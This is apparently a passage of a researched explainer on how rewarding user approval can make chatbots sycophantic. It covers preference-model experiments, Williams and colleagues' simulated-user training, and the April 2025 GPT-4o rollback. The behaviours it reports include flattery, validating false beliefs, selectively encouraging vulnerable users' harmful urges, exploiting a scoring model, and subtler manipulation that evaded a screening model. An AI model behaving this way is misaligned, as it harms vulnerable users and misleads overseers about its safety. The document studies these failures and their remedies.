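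The team then gave most new versions to randomly chosen users and compared their behaviour with that of users who kept the old version. In two of the most successful tests, engagement among active users rose by 18.2% and 11.2%. Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. None of the main response metrics measured whether the chatbot endorsed false beliefs, and a chatbot can become more cheerful and less preachy without doing so. This is good evidence that developers train on approval, but not that such training made this chatbot more sycophantic.

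Higher predicted approval also does not guarantee happier users. The team's scoring model rated the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring model. A test with real users can catch that problem, but it would miss the harm done by a chatbot that people enjoy using.

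### What one preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering replies. They used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N replies to the same message and the one that a preference model scores highest is selected. A larger N gives the preference model more influence.

Suppose the user from the lunch example asks whether the colleagues are plotting, and each reply has a 40% chance of confirming it. The table shows how often the winning reply would confirm the plot under three preference models.

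| Replies (N) | Always picks a confirming reply if there is one | Ignores whether replies confirm the plot | Always avoids a confirming reply if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 16% |
| 4 | 87% | 40% | 3% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 40% | Under 0.1% |

The experiment compared a standard preference model with two artificial ones like those in the outer columns. To find difficult cases, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 when it was instructed to validate and direct the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported disempowerment.

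The standard model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, produced results close to those in the middle column. Choosing the reply it scored highest did not substantially raise the rate of disempowering replies, as using raw user ratings might, but it did not substantially lower the rate either. The artificial model in the last column could fail only if all 32 replies were disempowering, so a better preference model could often have found a better reply.

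The flat average could hide opposite effects, with the standard model penalising replies that confirm delusions but rewarding confident instructions. Four published examples in which it scored the disempowering reply higher all concern everyday decisions. In one, a father going through a divorce asked what to do that night about his crying daughter. A reply with a clear plan scored 1.85, while one that gave similar advice but ended by asking about his own instincts scored 1.23. Many people would find the first reply more helpful, and rewarding it is very different from rewarding a reply that confirms a conspiracy.

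### When selection amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when selection of this kind makes a chatbot more sycophantic. For a user with a false belief, they prove that best-of-N changes the share of replies that agree with the belief by

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where A is 1 if a reply agrees and 0 if it does not. U is the reply's rank by score among everything the chatbot might have written, from 0 to 1. The covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing replies tend to rank higher. With two replies, the formula becomes

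change = 2 × p × (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of replies that agree before selection and d is how much higher agreeing replies rank on average. If half the replies agree and d is 0.2, selection raises the share from 50% to 60%. If only 1% agree, it rises to about 1.4%.

A single round of selection therefore does little to a chatbot that almost never confirms false beliefs, but even a mild preference could have a large effect over repeated rounds. If a developer trained each new version to reproduce the winning replies, and d stayed at 0.2, the share would grow from 1% to about 24% after ten rounds. This calculation is idealised, because real developers combine many rewards and may notice the change.

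The researchers tested how often real scoring models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then had publicly available models score them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. In a separate test, stronger selection for high-scoring replies made replies more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

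The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of questions, which is another reason to be cautious about the flat average for Claude's preference model. Most of these questions had known answers, so the mix could be quite different for users who write about a marriage or a suspected plot.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about repeatedly training a chatbot on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had language models play users, rate the chatbot's replies and, in some settings, continue the conversation. They then trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the process.

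In one setting, simulated users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and gave high ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. Although the chatbot had started with safety training, it learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Even when the researchers had only 2% of users reward such replies, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

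A developer could see good ratings and good advice in 98% of conversations while the chatbot harmed the people most likely to follow its advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The experiment shows that training can produce such targeting, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The researchers decided which users would reward harm, and the descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to identify, and they may reward less extreme replies. The chatbot was also small and is now old. Later studies, such as the one by Shapira and colleagues, explain why selection can amplify a preference, but they do not test whether it teaches a chatbot to single out vulnerable people.

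### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a released chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

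OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

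OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update largely because of their response.

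Approval therefore influenced the update twice. Thumbs ratings were part of the reward, and OpenAI also used them to judge A/B tests, along with direct comparisons and patterns of use. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will earn a high reward in training and also do well in the A/B tests. The tests could not reveal a problem caused by rewarding approval.

This is the strongest evidence that approval can make a released chatbot more sycophantic, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed. The episode also does not show a loop that kept strengthening itself. OpenAI reversed the update within days, and user feedback was among the signals it monitored when it recognised the problem. The reaction of a few test users over a short period poorly predicted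 what happened when everyone had the new version.

### Why did disempowerment potential rise in 2025?

A slower version of the same process might show up as a gradual rise in validation over many months. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in Claude conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. The sharpest increase came around June, but the share remained below 10% of rated conversations.

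The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models may have caused it. But the increase continued over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude, which makes growing flattery a less likely explanation, although a less flattering model could still make more decisions for its users.

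Software development also made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, while subjects such as mental health and relationships made up a growing share. This shift in topics cannot fully explain the rise in disempowerment potential, because that potential also rose within the high-risk topics.

Users may also have told Claude more about their difficulties. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability, up considerably from a year earlier. A larger share of the people rating conversations may have been vulnerable, or the same kinds of people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues think the general population is unlikely to have become so much more vulnerable in a year.

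Finally, better models may have given people fewer reasons to complain. The rise in the positivity rate from about 73% to nearly 84% is consistent with that explanation. If the rate rose only because Claude failed at fewer ordinary tasks, and everything else stayed the same, the number of ratings would fall by about 13%. Every other kind of conversation would then have a share of the sample about 15% larger than before. That could explain a small rise in disempowerment potential, but not a doubling.

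The thumbs data cannot establish which of these explanations is right, because the models, the topics and the people giving ratings all changed at once. The researchers also sampled about the same number of conversations from each full month, so the data can show what share of rated conversations was affected, but not how many people were. The share with signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in Claude's general traffic that December. With a gap that large, even a small change in who gives ratings could greatly affect the trend.

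The rate of these signs then partly declined. This does not fit a process that steadily strengthens itself, but one partial decline cannot rule out such a process.

Researchers could isolate the model's role by giving the same user messages to each version of Claude and comparing the replies. To test whether people who want validation stay longer, they would also need to follow the same users across versions, which the thumbs data do not do. The engagement tests in *CharacterFlywheel* show that people used some new versions more, but not whether the people who stayed were the ones who wanted validation. The last step of the argument is therefore the least certain.

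### Demand from users or choices by developers?

Developers decide how much weight to give user approval. OpenAI said it was one of several rewards, along with correctness, safety and the company's own guidelines. Depending on that weight, the same users can get very different chatbots. After targeted training by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a relationship stress test, which also suggests that developers can reduce validation even if users like it.

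Chatbots can also become sycophantic without user approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. One of the two behaviours they looked for was moving towards an answer that someone suggests in the question. Every model already did this after learning only to predict text, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from someone who is usually wrong.

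The second behaviour is dropping an answer when the user objects. Models that had learned only to predict text rarely did this, but every version with further training did it more often, including versions that had learned to imitate sample replies but had not yet trained on preferences. Approval could still have influenced those versions indirectly, since developers sometimes use existing chatbots to write the sample replies. But Yao and colleagues' results make it hard to blame sycophancy on preference training alone.

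Replacing human raters with automated graders does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with graders that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the graders emphasised the values than when they played them down. The effect was modest, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, a developer could make a chatbot more sycophantic without any user ratings by asking an AI grader to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness.

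Developers do care about demand, however. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because test users liked it, and *CharacterFlywheel* used engagement as its main measure of success. A company that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree may fear losing users to a more agreeable competitor. Demand can therefore influence which models companies release, as well as how they train them.

Anthropic adds that reducing sycophancy will not remove all the disempowering patterns in its data. That is true of scripts and verdicts, which a chatbot can provide without flattering the user. It is less convincing for false beliefs, since excessive agreement was the most common way Claude distorted reality. The present evidence suggests that user demand pushes chatbots towards validation, but developers' choices largely determine whether they provide it.

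### Rewarding what users would endorse later

The most direct remedy is to reward replies that people still approve of after they have seen the consequences. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not explain in either of its accounts how it would measure this. Sharma and colleagues proposed training on long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users from time to time, but did not test either idea.

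A delayed rating would have to come late enough for the harm to appear. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot again after deciding. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks. A rating collected an hour after a user sends an angry message might be similarly misleading. But after a month, fewer people would respond, and they might not remember which reply had influenced them.

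Sharma and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could remember a user's values and so distort them less. This could backfire, because a person's values also indicate what that person is likely to want to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points.

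Developers could instead correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × A

Here A is again 1 if the reply agrees, λ sets the size of the penalty, and the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. They prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a chatbot with it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is difficult to know when a belief is false. A grader can check a claim about vaccines, but it usually cannot check whether the user's manager is plotting against them.

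Williams and colleagues had a language model remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the screening model missed. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped even less, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, making it look safer than it was.

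After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even if users in an A/B test liked the new version. This approach doesn't require predicting what users will think in a month, but it depends on the company acting on its test results when users like a model that fails.

A developer could test delayed ratings as a training signal by training one preference model on users' immediate ratings and another on their later ratings of the same replies. Using each model to choose among the same 32 replies would show whether later ratings lead to less validation, and whether the difference is large enough to justify waiting for them.
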